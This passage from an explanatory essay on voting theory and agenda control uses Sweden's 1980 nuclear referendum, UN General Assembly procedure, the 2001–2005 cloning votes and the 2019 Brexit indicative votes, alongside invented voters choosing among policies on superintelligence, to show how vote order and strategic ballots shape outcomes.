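| 3 | Centre, Communists and Christian Democrats | Close the six operating reactors within ten years and start no new ones | 1,846,911 | 38.7% |
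| Blank | – | – | 157,103 | 3.3% |

Lines 1 and 2 had the same text on the front of the ballot paper. The back of line 1 was blank, while the back of line 2 listed further measures, including public ownership and a tax on excess profits from hydropower. The Moderates would not support line 2, mainly because of the public ownership clause. But for a voter who cared only about the reactors, the two lines were practically the same.

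No line won a majority in Sweden. Full Fact's *Scottish independence* discusses a list of six referendums with several options, held between 1931 and 1992. Only Finland's and Puerto Rico's gave one option more than half the vote. Newfoundland, Guam and New Zealand held a second round, but Sweden did not, so its voters never chose directly between line 2 and line 3.

Line 2 finished only 22,433 votes ahead of line 3, less than half a percentage point. If slightly more than that number of line 2's supporters had chosen line 1, line 3 would have come first, although 58% of voters would still have backed the text that lines 1 and 2 shared. According to county figures from Statistiska centralbyrån, line 3 did come first in 14 of the 24 counties, but in 13 of those, lines 1 and 2 together had more votes. In Stockholm County, for example, line 3 led with 38.8%, while the other two had 25.4% and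 32.7%.

The combined 58% suggests, but doesn't prove, that most voters preferred the slow phase-out to the fast one. Some line 2 voters may have cared so much about public ownership, or disliked the Moderates so much, that they would have preferred line 3 to line 1. A ballot with separate questions on the speed of the phase-out and the ownership of power plants would have shown which speed most voters preferred, without dividing the supporters of a slow phase-out.

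The ballot also had no option for voters who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently. All three lines promised an eventual end to it, so every vote except the blank ones was formally a vote for a phase-out. In *Moderaterna och sanningen*, the economist Åke Sundström later dismissed lines 1 and 2 as purely tactical and claimed that the Moderates wanted to keep nuclear power but found it inconvenient to admit. His article is a polemic, but the missing option does make the result harder to interpret. Similarly, if the 100 invented voters had to choose among Delay, Conditional and Never, all 100 would vote for a restriction on superintelligence, including the 36 whose first choice is Build.

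People also described the same option in opposite ways. Sweden had six reactors in operation, and line 1 would double that number before closing any. *Swedish Public Discussion on Nuclear Power* (Kälvermark, 1980), written a month before the vote, summarised line 1 as an expansion to 12 reactors. The ballot paper called it a phase-out. A pamphlet from the campaign Linje 2 (1980) promised to phase out nuclear power sensibly, after using it for 20 to 25 years. Folkkampanjen, the anti-nuclear campaign that supported line 3, considered the referendum an example of political manipulation. "Expansion" and "phase-out" were both accurate, since each described a different stage of the plan, but a voter who heard only one would have had a poor idea of what line 1 meant.

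The slow phase-out had no end date on the ballot. Parliament added one in June 1980, when it decided to use all 12 reactors and close them by 2010. In 1988 it decided to close the first two in 1995 and 1996, a decision the energy minister called "irrevocable". A three-party agreement cancelled those dates in 1991, and parliament abolished the 2010 deadline in 1997, as Vattenfall recounts. The text that 58% of voters had supported allowed the dates to be dropped, because it tied the pace of closure to the need for electricity. Six reactors are still running.

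## How the order of votes changes the result

Swedish voters chose among all three lines at once. Parliaments and international assemblies usually vote on options in steps, so someone has to decide which step comes first. The order of the votes and the rule for eliminating options together make up what theorists call the agenda.

The two common agendas are pairwise elimination, in which the winner of each vote faces the next option, and a series of yes-or-no votes, in which members either accept each proposal or keep what they have.

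The examples here assume sincere voting, in which people follow their true rankings at every step. Voters who look ahead can sometimes get a result they prefer by voting against their true rankings.

### Any of the four options can win

With the rankings of the 100 invented voters, a chair who controls the order of a pairwise elimination can get any result:

| Order | First vote | Second vote | Third vote |
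|---|---|---|---|
| Build against Conditional, then Never, then Delay | Build, 69–31 | Never, 64–36 | **Delay**, 67–33 |
| Never against Delay, then Conditional, then Build | Delay, 67–33 | Conditional, 100–0 | **Build**, 69–31 |
| Conditional against Delay, then Build, then Never | Conditional, 100–0 | Build, 69–31 | **Never**, 64–36 |
| Build against Never, then Delay, then Conditional | Never, 64–36 | Delay, 67–33 | **Conditional**, 100–0 |

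The first order gives the strangest result, because the group ends up with Delay even though all 100 voters prefer Conditional. Conditional is eliminated in the first vote, so voters never choose between it and Delay. This happens even though each vote has a clear majority.

With only three options, an option can't win if everyone prefers one of the others to it. Suppose everyone prefers X to Z, and Z wins the last vote against Y. Everyone who voted for Z over Y must also prefer X to Y, so Y could not have eliminated X earlier. With four options, Z can win, because Y can eliminate X and then lose to the fourth option, which Z beats in the last vote.

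Four options allow 12 orders, because the first two enter together. Five of these orders end in Build, three in Conditional, three in Never and only one in Delay. Entering late helps an option. Never wins all three orders in which it comes last, because Build beats Conditional and Delay to reach the final vote, then loses to Never. Build also wins whenever it comes last, because its final opponent is always Conditional. A chair who favoured Never or Build would only need to put that option last.

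A Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head to head, would survive all 12 orders. Circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, seem to be rare in real elections, so the order of the votes in a pairwise elimination may often make no difference.

### Yes-or-no votes against the status quo

Yes-or-no votes depend on the order in a different way. Ines, Omar and Ruth, the original three voters, had a Condorcet winner, yet a chair who stopped at the first proposal to pass could get Delay, Conditional or Never from them by choosing the order. The 100 voters have no Condorcet winner, but the same procedure gives Never in every order, because Conditional and Delay both lose to Build and only Never can pass.

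The order matters for the 100 voters if voting continues after a proposal passes, with the newly adopted policy as the one to beat. There are six orders for the three restrictions:

| Order of proposals | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, Delay, Never | Only Never passes | Never |
| Delay, Conditional, Never | Only Never passes | Never |
| Conditional, Never, Delay | Never passes, then Delay replaces it | Delay |
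| Delay, Never, Conditional | Never passes, then Conditional replaces it | Conditional |
| Never, Conditional, Delay | Never passes, then Conditional replaces it | Conditional |
| Never, Delay, Conditional | Never passes, then Delay, then Conditional | Conditional |

Deciding when to stop voting therefore gives a chair as much power over the result as setting the order. In the last row, a chair could get a permanent ban by closing the meeting after one vote, a fixed halt by closing it after two, or a conditional ban by closing it after three.

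### When someone can propose anything

Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that an agenda can lead a group even further when its options aren't limited to a fixed list. He considered policies that vary along two or more dimensions, where every policy usually loses a majority vote to some other. When that is so, a finite series of majority votes can move the group from any policy to any other, with the new proposal winning each time. Someone who controlled the proposals could therefore lead the group from any starting policy to their own favourite, or to one that everybody hates.

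In this invented example of the method, each policy is a pair of numbers. The first measures how strictly the policy restricts development, and the second measures how widely it spreads control of the technology. Today's policy is (0, 0). A negative first number means that development is subsidized, and a negative second number means that control is more concentrated than today. Asha's ideal is today's policy, Bruno's is (6, 0) and Clara's is (0, 6). The group starts at a rough compromise, (2, 2).

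| Vote | New proposal | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.9, 3.9) | Bruno and Clara |
| 2 | (3.9, −3.8) | Asha and Bruno |
| 3 | (−3.8, −3.8) | Asha and Clara |
| 4 | (9.7, 9.7) | Bruno and Clara |

Each proposal is almost the mirror image of the current policy across the line through two voters' ideal points. It falls just short of the exact mirror image, so it is slightly closer to both ideal points and those two voters accept it, but the third voter may lose a great deal. After four votes, all three voters would rather have stayed at (2, 2), because Asha is now 13.7 units from her ideal point, up from 2.8, and Bruno and Clara are each 10.4 units from theirs, up from 4.5.

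McKelvey proved that such a path exists, but he did not show that real groups follow one. The person in control would have to know what everyone wants and be free to propose any policy. Nobody else could make a counter-proposal, and the voters would have to keep accepting tiny gains without considering where the next vote might lead. In a large group with well-balanced opinions, reaching an extreme policy could also take very many votes.

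Legislatures have rules that block most of these paths. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that a group can reach a stable result if its rules make it settle one issue at a time. The three ideals are 0, 0 and 6 on both strictness and control, so the median on each issue is 0. The group would settle at (0, 0), and no vote on a single issue could move it.

That policy is what Asha wanted. Bruno and Clara would both prefer (3, 3), halfway between their ideals, but they could reach it only by trading one issue for the other. Separate questions on speed and ownership would have made Sweden's referendum easier to interpret, but they would also have prevented deals of this kind.

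### Experiments with real committees

Charles Plott and Michael Levine arranged the votes by which a flying club chose its new aircraft, the case that Dowding cites against Mackie. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they tested in the laboratory whether an agenda could steer people who had real preferences and no reason to cooperate with the organiser.

Each committee member earned an amount of money that depended on which option the committee chose, and different members earned the most from different options. Members did not know one another's payments. The agenda divided the options into two sets, and the committee chose one set by majority vote. It repeated this process with the remaining options until only one was left. Plott and Levine changed the divisions but kept the payments fixed, so they could isolate the effect of the agenda.

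The agenda had a large effect, and the committees mostly chose the option that Plott and Levine had designed it to produce. The two researchers made their predictions by assuming that some people back the set of options that contains their favourite, some avoid the set that contains their least favourite, and others go by the average value of each set. The results apply best to tightly run meetings, because the committee members could not rewrite the agenda or learn much about what the others wanted.

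Sets are a natural way to organise a debate on superintelligence. One chair might ask first whether there should be any legal barrier to development, and then whether it should be permanent. Another might ask first about a permanent ban and then, if the group rejected it, about any barrier at all. If a temporary barrier won, a final vote would decide between Conditional and Delay. For the 100 invented voters, the results would be:

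| First question | If everyone backs the set with their favourite | If everyone avoids the set with their least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Should there be any barrier? | Conditional | Build |
| Should there be a permanent ban? | Build | Never |

In the left-hand column, Conditional wins on the first agenda because 64 voters want some barrier, 67 want it to be temporary, and all 100 prefer Conditional to Delay. On the second agenda, 67 voters first reject a permanent ban. The 33 who wanted one then switch to their second choice, Build, which beats any barrier by 69 to 31. Both opening questions sound fair, and a chair could choose between them without meaning to influence the result.

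### The power to make a single offer

Agenda control can work through a single vote. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), studied an official who makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a majority votes no, the status quo stays, so voters compare the offer with it. The worse the status quo is for them, the more the official can ask for.

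Suppose an assembly is deciding how long to halt the development of superintelligence. The median member wants ten years. Every member dislikes a halt that is too long as much as one that is too short by the same number of years. A committee that wants the longest possible halt writes the only proposal. If the assembly rejects it, development continues, which is the same as a halt of zero years.

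Zero is ten years away from what the median member wants, so that member will accept anything less than ten years too long. So will everyone who wants a longer halt than the median member. The committee can propose 19 years and win. Its power shrinks as the status quo gets closer to ten:

| Policy if the assembly votes no | Longest halt the committee could get |
|---|---|
| No halt | Just under 20 years |
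| A 4-year halt | Just under 16 years |
| An 8-year halt | Just under 12 years |
| A 10-year halt | 10 years |

With a different committee, the same assembly could end up with a very short halt or none. A committee that wanted a two-year halt would propose one, and the median member would prefer that to no halt. A committee that wanted no halt would propose nothing. If a treaty had already imposed a 30-year halt, the advantage would pass to supporters of development. The median member would rather end the halt at once than keep it for 30 years, so a committee that favoured Build could propose ending it immediately and win the vote.

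Romer and Rosenthal found signs of this power in Oregon, where local voters had to approve school budgets and the law set a fallback amount if they refused. Districts where the fallback was too low to run the schools tended to spend more. But in the model, the official knows a lot and the voters get no second chance. An assembly that expected a better proposal next month could turn down the 19-year halt.

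Among the 100 invented voters, Never is the only restriction that a majority prefers to Build. A committee that favoured Conditional but could make only one offer would therefore have to choose between offering a permanent ban and leaving development unrestricted.

### How the UN General Assembly orders its votes

The UN General Assembly is the closest thing to a world legislature, with one vote for each member state. Most of its resolutions are recommendations, so it could not ban superintelligence by itself, but it could call for a treaty. Its *Rules of Procedure* leave fewer choices to the chair than the agendas above do. If several proposals deal with the same question, the Assembly votes on them in the order states submitted them, unless it decides otherwise. After each vote, it may decide whether to vote on the next one.

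The Assembly votes on amendments before it votes on the proposal they would change. It starts with the amendment "furthest removed in substance" from the original, then takes the next furthest, and so on. If adopting one amendment necessarily means rejecting another, the Assembly doesn't vote on the second. Members then vote on the amended text as a whole.

Whether a state submits its idea as an amendment or as a separate proposal could decide the outcome. Suppose the 100 invented voters are states and one of them proposes Never. Without amendments, the proposal passes by 64 to 36. But if a second state moves an amendment to lift the ban once certain conditions are met, the amendment passes by 67 to 33 and turns the proposal into Conditional. The amended proposal then fails against the status quo by 69 to 31, so development continues. If the second state had instead submitted Conditional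 as a separate proposal before the vote on Never, Conditional would have failed and Never would still have passed.

Amending a draft in this way puts the status quo last, and Build won every pairwise elimination in which it came last. The rules define an amendment as a motion that only adds to, deletes from or revises part of a proposal. Adding a sentence on how to lift a ban could easily meet that definition, even though it would change the policy completely.

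It could also be hard to decide which amendment is furthest removed from the draft. If the draft called for voluntary safety tests, most delegates would agree that Never was furthest. They might disagree about whether Delay or Conditional came next, just as Maya and Jonas put those options in different places on the line because their forecasts differed.

A motion to adjourn the debate takes precedence over all these votes. Any member may make one while the Assembly is discussing an item. Two members may speak for the motion and two against, and the vote follows immediately. Abstentions don't count, so the motion passes if more members vote yes than no.

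A motion to adjourn adds another option, deciding nothing for now, and is voted on first. If the 100 states expected the debate to end in Conditional, 69 of them would rather keep the status quo and might vote to adjourn, compared with only 36 if they expected it to end in Never.

### The cloning votes, 2001 to 2005

The UN's attempt to ban human cloning is an instructive real case. In 2001, France and Germany asked the General Assembly to draft a treaty quickly, as Dawn's *UN delays draft treaty on human cloning* (2003) recounts. Almost all states opposed reproductive cloning, which aims at the birth of a cloned child, but they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos for medical research. In 2002 they postponed the question for a year.

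By the autumn of 2003, the Assembly's Legal Committee had two drafts before it. Costa Rica's draft called for a treaty against all human cloning. The United States and 64 other countries supported it, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN to revisit cloning in one year*. Belgium's draft would have banned reproductive cloning and let each state choose how to control other forms, through a ban, a moratorium or legislation. Costa Rica's draft had the lower document number, so under the usual rule the committee would probably have voted on it first.

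On November 6, 2003, Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved that a United Nations committee postpone the question of a treaty against human cloning for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, so the committee voted on neither of the two competing drafts. The United Nations press release lists 17 more states as absent. One more no vote would have produced a tie, which defeats a motion in committee.

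Iran relied on the rule for adjourning a debate, which gave its motion precedence over both drafts. Spain's delegate objected that no rule allowed the committee to postpone an item for two years, and that Iran was really offering a draft decision. The objection mattered because Iran had introduced its motion on October 31, after states had submitted the two drafts. If the motion had been treated as an ordinary proposal, the committee would have voted on it last unless it changed the order.

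The speeches and roll call show that postponement drew support from states with different aims. Belgium had sponsored one of the drafts but spoke in favour of the motion because it thought a vote on either draft would be divisive. France and Germany voted for it while still asking for a ban as soon as possible. India supported it and said that all states agreed on banning reproductive cloning but not on how. The United States, Costa Rica, Spain and Italy voted against it. Uganda also voted against it because it wanted a total ban, although it belonged to the organisation that had proposed the motion.

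RFE/RL (2003) treated the result as a loss for the United States, whose diplomats had pressed the committee to vote on the total ban. We can't tell whether the ban would have passed, because the delay kept the committee from voting on it. Some of the 79 states that voted against the delay may not have supported Costa Rica's draft, and the abstaining and absent states could have changed the result either way.

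The committee's decision to put off the cloning question until 2005 held for less than five weeks. A committee only makes recommendations to the full General Assembly, and supporters of a total ban prepared a new draft and planned to force a second vote there. On December 9, before the meeting began, delegates agreed as a compromise to return to the question in 2004. The United Kingdom was "profoundly disappointed", and Egypt warned that overriding a committee in this way could set a bad precedent, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda*.

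When the debate reopened in October 2004, the two sides had barely moved. Costa Rica again proposed a total ban, while others wanted an exception for therapeutic research (United Nations, 2004). The delegates could not agree on a treaty, so they turned to a nonbinding declaration.

| Date | Body | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 6, 2003 | Legal Committee | Postpone for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
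| December 9, 2003 | General Assembly | Return to the question in 2004 | Consensus | – | – |
| February 18, 2005 | Legal Committee | Recommend a declaration, as amended | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| March 8, 2005 | General Assembly | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The UN declaration on human cloning calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). A supporter of the total ban could read "inasmuch as" to mean "because", while a government that allowed therapeutic cloning could read it to mean "to the extent that". The phrase is about as open to interpretation as "not lifted before" in the Statement on Superintelligence.

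Abstentions also make the final victory look larger than it was. The 84 states in favour were 71% of those that voted yes or no, but only 44% of the UN's 191 members. After four years, the UN had no treaty even against reproductive cloning, the one thing India said every state wanted to ban. The drafts had tied that ban to the dispute over research, and the motion to postpone came before any vote that might have separated the two issues.

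A debate on superintelligence could stall in the same way. Most states might support some restriction but disagree about whether it should be permanent. Supporters of Conditional might then help postpone the question for fear that Never would win. The cloning delegates could expect to face the same choice a year or two later, but companies might build superintelligence during a delay of that length.

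### The vote on AI governance in November 2026

The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, also divided over AI in November 2026. It approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, gives 42 abstentions. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, since abstentions don't count as votes.

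The draft supports two bodies that the Assembly created in August 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance. It also affirms the UN's role in discussing AI for development and leaves out military uses. It does not address permission to build superintelligence. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a 72news.ru report based on the Russian state news agency TASS.

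The bodies had wide support. The Assembly had agreed without a vote to create them, and in February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting no (AP, 2026). European countries voted with Russia and China in February, but in November the European Union spoke against the Russian text. The 79 to 57 count is therefore a poor measure of how many states want the UN to have a role in AI.

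Several objections were about order. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected to the content as well, saying the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the next global dialogue.

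EconoTimes mentions no vote on amendments to the AI draft. The committee did reject an amendment to a separate text on international trade, by 110 to 50 with five abstentions. It then approved the trade text by 134 to 3.

The AI draft won 58% of the yes and no votes, enough for the simple majority that committees require. The full Assembly requires two-thirds for "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security. Under that rule, the draft would have needed 91 of the same votes and would have failed. The list of important questions in the rules does not include AI, but the Assembly can add to it by a simple majority. States that preferred the status quo could try to win such an addition before a vote on superintelligence. The Assembly was due to take up the Russian draft in December 2026.

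## How voters can gain by misreporting their rankings

A chair who sets the order of votes can predict the result only if people vote sincerely, and they may have good reason not to. When Ines falsely claimed to prefer Never to Conditional, she created a circle and kept development going. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that every reasonable voting rule has this kind of weakness. Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, as did the economist Mark Satterthwaite, independently, in 1975.

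The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings into a winner. No such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- Voters may submit any ranking.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner and never uses chance.
- At least three options can win.
- No voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins.
- No voter can ever get a better result by misreporting their ranking while the other ballots stay the same.

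The proof leads back to Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule that nobody can manipulate picks Conditional. Omar then changes his ballot but keeps every option that was below Conditional below it. The winner can't change to another option, such as Delay. If his first ballot ranked Delay above Conditional, a voter with that true ranking would gain by submitting the second ballot. If it ranked Delay below Conditional, the second ballot does too, so a voter whose true ranking matched the second ballot would gain by submitting the first.

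The rule therefore has to ignore most of what is on a ballot, much like a rule that meets Arrow's independence condition. We can use the rule to build a group ranking. To compare two options, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which one wins. The resulting ranking meets Arrow's other conditions, so it must have a dictator, and that voter also decides the winner under the original rule.

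With only two options, voters have no reason to lie under majority rule. Even with more options, they have no reason to lie if the organisers draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, because naming anything but their real favourite can only hurt them. For the 100 invented voters, this method would give Build a 36% chance of winning, Never 33% and Conditional 31%. Gibbard, who studied the method in 1977, thought it left too much to chance.

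Voters can also gain by misreporting when they grade the options instead of ranking them. When Ines, Omar and Ruth graded the four options, Delay won with a median of Acceptable. Omar's first choice was Conditional, which he graded Good. If he changes his grades for Delay and Never to Terrible, both medians fall to Terrible and Conditional wins with a median of Poor.

### Two manipulations by the 100 voters

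In a two-round runoff, each voter names one option, and if none has a majority, the top two go to a second vote. The 100 voters split 36 for Build, 33 for Never and 31 for Conditional. In the second round, Never beats Build by 64 to 36, which is the worst result for the 36 who want to build. If four of them back Conditional in the first round instead, Conditional rises to 35 votes and Build falls to 32. Conditional then beats Never by 67 to 33, so Build's supporters get their second choice.

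The other groups can respond. Never's supporters prefer Build to Conditional, so two of them could vote for Build in the first round. That would put Build and Conditional in the runoff, which Build would win. Four of Conditional's supporters could then vote for Never to bring back the original runoff. This has no natural end, because whichever option is about to win, there is another that at least 64 voters prefer.

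Under the Borda count, Conditional wins with 198 points and Build comes second with 174. If the 33 voters who want a permanent ban falsely rank Conditional last, below Delay, Conditional falls to 165 points and Build wins with an unchanged 174. These voters prefer Build to Conditional, so they gain from the false ranking, and only 25 of them need to submit it.

If too many people try this, everyone can end up worse off. Suppose the 36 Build supporters also move Conditional below Delay, to make sure Build wins. Delay now has 167 points. The 31 Conditional supporters see that their favourite has no chance and put Delay first to stop Build. Delay wins with 198 points, although all 100 voters prefer Conditional to it.

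### When everyone looks ahead

In a pairwise elimination, voters can work out what each vote would lead to. Take the order that ended in Delay: Build against Conditional, then Never, then Delay. If everyone knows everyone else's ranking, they can reason backwards:

1. In the last vote, Build or Conditional would beat Delay, but Never would lose to it.
2. In the second vote, choosing Never therefore means getting Delay. If Build is still in, the real choice is between Build and Delay, and Build wins by 69 to 31. If Conditional is still in, it wins unanimously.
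3. In the first vote, then, the choice really is between Build and Conditional, and Build wins by 69 to 31.

In the second vote, the 33 who most want a permanent ban vote against it. They know that it would lose to Delay, their last choice, so they settle for Build. Foresight changes the result of all four orders:

| Order | Sincere result | Result with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Build against Conditional, then Never, then Delay | Delay | Build |
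| Never against Delay, then Conditional, then Build | Build | Never |
| Conditional against Delay, then Build, then Never | Never | Conditional |
| Build against Never, then Delay, then Conditional | Conditional | Build |

When voters look ahead, six of the 12 possible orders end in Build, three in Conditional and three in Never. None now ends in Delay, the only result that all voters rank below the same alternative.

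The order still matters when voters look ahead. A chair who wants Never to win only has to put it last if voters are sincere, but the last option always loses if they look ahead. With voters who look ahead, the chair should put Build last, because only Never would beat it in the final vote. Voters who foresee this and want to avoid Build have to keep Never in until the end.

### Amendments meant to sink a proposal

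Someone who moves a wrecking amendment hopes it will make the whole proposal fail, and would vote against the amended text too. When the 100 voters were states voting sincerely on Never, an amendment that turned it into Conditional passed, and the amended proposal then failed by 69 to 31. A state that wanted Build could move that amendment to make the proposal fail.

States that look ahead would treat the vote on the amendment as a choice between Never, which would pass, and Build. The 31 Conditional supporters would vote against the amendment, and it would fail by 64 to 36. But they would be voting against the policy they like best, which a government that had promised its citizens a conditional ban might find hard to explain. A wrecking amendment can therefore work even on delegates who recognise it. They may also not recognise it, because a state that sincerely wanted Conditional could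 propose the same text. Another way to wreck a conditional policy is to write conditions that nobody could meet.

The 69 votes against the amended proposal come from both extremes. With these rankings, both groups are voting sincerely, but similar alliances can form among people who rank Conditional second and see it as a compromise. Those who rank Never first may vote against Conditional in the hope of a permanent ban later, and those who rank Build first may do so in the hope of no ban at all, though at most one group can get the outcome it hopes for.

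### The Brexit votes of 2019

The British House of Commons faced several options of this kind in 2019. In a referendum three years earlier, 52% of voters had chosen to leave the European Union. Prime Minister Theresa May then negotiated a withdrawal deal that fell between a clean break and a close relationship. If the Commons did not approve a deal by the deadline, the country would leave without one unless it obtained an extension or cancelled its departure.

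The Commons rejected essentially the same deal three times:

| Date | For the deal | Against |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | 202 | 432 |
| March 12 | 242 | 391 |
| March 29 | 286 | 344 |

In January, 118 of May's own Conservative MPs voted against her Brexit deal, many because they wanted a cleaner break. They joined opposition MPs who wanted closer ties with the EU or a second referendum.

After the second defeat, the Conservative MP Oliver Letwin moved an amendment to take control of parliamentary business from the government for a day. It passed by 329 to 302, according to *Identifying Brexit voting patterns in the British House of Commons* (2021). MPs used the time for "indicative votes", non-binding votes that could show whether any option had a majority. They could vote for as many options as they liked. According to UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019), the Speaker selected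 eight of the 16 motions for the first round on March 27. He selected four for the second round on April 1. The second-round results come from UK Parliament's *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019).

| Option | March 27, for–against | April 1, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory public vote | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Customs union with the EU | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237–307 | – |
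| Common market 2.0, with single market access and a customs arrangement | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Cancelling Brexit to avoid leaving without a deal | 184–293 | – |
| Parliamentary supremacy, a process that could lead to cancelling Brexit | – | 191–292 |
| Leaving without a deal | 160–400 | – |
| Contingent preferential arrangements | 139–422 | – |
| Membership of two looser European trade groupings | 65–377 | – |

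None of the 12 votes produced a majority in favour. The Labour MP Hilary Benn told the Commons that MPs had "voted in favour of nothing" and that the country would leave without a deal in 11 days unless May acted (Hansard, 2019).

MPs couldn't even agree on which option had come first, and three different readings of the figures were reasonable. Peter Bottomley proposed a runoff between May's deal and the public vote, which had the most votes in favour that evening. Graham Jones ranked the customs union first because it had lost by the smallest margin. Vicky Ford pointed out that May's deal had received more support three days earlier than any of the four options.

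MPs later rejected a third round planned for April 8. May got more time from the EU and announced her resignation in May. Her successor, Boris Johnson, brought back a revised deal, and on October 22 the Commons approved his bill in principle by 329 to 299. Minutes later it rejected his timetable by 322 to 308, according to *Dissent and Rebellion in the House of Commons* (2019). Johnson then secured an election, won a large majority and passed the deal in a new Parliament.

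### Whether a majority existed all along

Twelve failed motions don't prove that no option could have beaten the others. Each vote compared one option with whatever would happen if it failed, and MPs could disagree about what that was. Ines, Omar and Ruth could reject Conditional in the same way. It beats each alternative head to head, but in a yes-or-no vote Ines might vote no in the hope of getting Build, and Ruth in the hope of getting Never.

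C. J. Tyson, writing for VoxEU in 2019, tried to work out how MPs ranked three final outcomes: leaving the EU with a deal, leaving without one, and remaining. For each outcome, Tyson chose one vote to identify strong supporters and another to identify weaker ones. An MP who backed May's deal in January counted as a strong supporter of a deal, while one who waited until the third vote counted as a weak one. Tyson assumed that MPs preferred the outcomes they had supported more strongly, and used political judgement to fill the remaining gaps.

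A deal beat no deal by an enormous margin under every setting Tyson tried. Whether it also beat remaining depended largely on a group of Labour MPs who had supported none of the outcomes in the selected votes. If enough of them preferred a deal, it was the Condorcet winner. Otherwise, either remaining was the Condorcet winner or there was a cycle, in which a deal beat no deal, no deal beat remaining, and remaining beat a deal.

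Supporters of no deal would have lost a straight vote against a deal. Because of the possible circle, they needed remaining in the EU to stay an option, even though it was the outcome they most wanted to prevent. Supporters of Build could be in a similar position if Conditional would beat it in a straight vote. They might want Never to stay on the agenda as a threat that kept the supporters of restriction divided.

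Tyson's method infers MPs' preferences from their votes. An MP who tactically voted against an acceptable option would appear not to support it, so strategic voting would distort the rankings. The results make a Condorcet winner plausible, but they can't show whether there was one.

### What the MPs' motives were

Kenneth Clarke, the Conservative who proposed the customs union, was sure that tactical voting had defeated it. After it lost by three votes, he told the Commons, "We cannot go on with everybody voting against every proposition" (Parallel Parliament, *EU*, 2019). He said that supporters of a second referendum had nothing against his motion but had rejected it because they expected to get their referendum. He made the same complaint about Scottish nationalists who wanted common market 2.0.

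The list of votes in Hansard fits part of this account. Caroline Lucas of the Greens and Jo Swinson of the Liberal Democrats, who wanted another referendum, voted against the customs union alongside Johnson and Jacob Rees-Mogg, who wanted a cleaner break. It would have passed if two of its 276 opponents had changed sides. The Scottish nationalists withheld their support but did not vote against it.

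Anna Soubry, who had left the Conservatives over Brexit, gave a different explanation. She said many MPs could not support the customs union because it did not include alignment with EU regulations. A sincere voter could have made that objection to the policy. But she also thought a package combining the customs union, regulatory alignment and a referendum had a very good chance of passing two days later. An MP who shared that belief had a good tactical reason to reject the customs union on its own.

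We can't tell from the record of votes which reason mattered more. MPs also had to consider their constituents and their parties. Labour told its MPs how to vote on some motions, while the Conservatives let theirs vote freely. Clarke also exaggerated when he said everybody voted against everything, because almost three-quarters of MPs had supported at least two options in the first round.

The growing support for May's deal is better evidence that expectations mattered. Between January and the end of March it gained 84 votes with hardly any change to its content. Johnson was among those who switched for the third vote, when the government was warning Brexit supporters that Brexit might never happen. For them, the likely alternative to the deal had become worse. Party pressure and hopes of promotion could also explain some of the switches.

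An earlier set of votes in the Commons leaves the same uncertainty. On February 4, 2003, MPs voted on how to reform the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, and rejected every option. A proposal for a chamber with 80% of its members elected lost by only 284 to 281, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2003). Four Conservatives voted for chambers that were 60% and 100% elected, but not for the 80% version, their party's official policy. Their support would have carried it, as a motion in UK Parliament's *Conservative Members And Lords Reform* (2003) pointed out. It's hard to see why anyone would sincerely accept 60% and 100% but not 80%. The motion gives no reason, and some of the four may have been confused.

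### How many people vote strategically

Voters can plan this way only if they know a good deal about one another. Build's supporters need to know that their favourite will meet Never in the runoff and lose. Suppose the polls are slightly wrong, and Conditional has 33 supporters and Never has 31. Build would then meet Conditional in the runoff and win. If six of Build's supporters had switched to Conditional as a precaution, they would have eliminated their own favourite. Bryson Gillette's survey on superhuman AI had a margin of error of 2.2 points, enough to hide a difference this small.

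Many people seem to consider how others will vote. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) cites an estimate by Eggers and Vivyan that roughly 35% of British voters were strategic, and one by Kawai and Watanabe of 63% to 85% for Japan. These voters did not necessarily vote against their favourite, because a strategic voter whose favourite is a serious contender will usually vote for it anyway.

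There is also evidence of substantial strategic voting in two-round elections. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* found almost no research on how common it is outside the laboratory under instant-runoff voting and several newer methods, so it would be hard to say how often voters would misreport their rankings in a world referendum that used one of these methods.

States are better placed to vote strategically than citizens. They have diplomats to find out what other governments want, and they can instruct their delegates how to vote. One state is also far more likely to change the result, because the UN General Assembly has fewer than 200 votes. The motion to postpone the cloning question passed by a single vote, with support from states that wanted quite different treaties. But a state's vote is usually public, which makes it harder for a government to oppose a policy it has promised to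 support.

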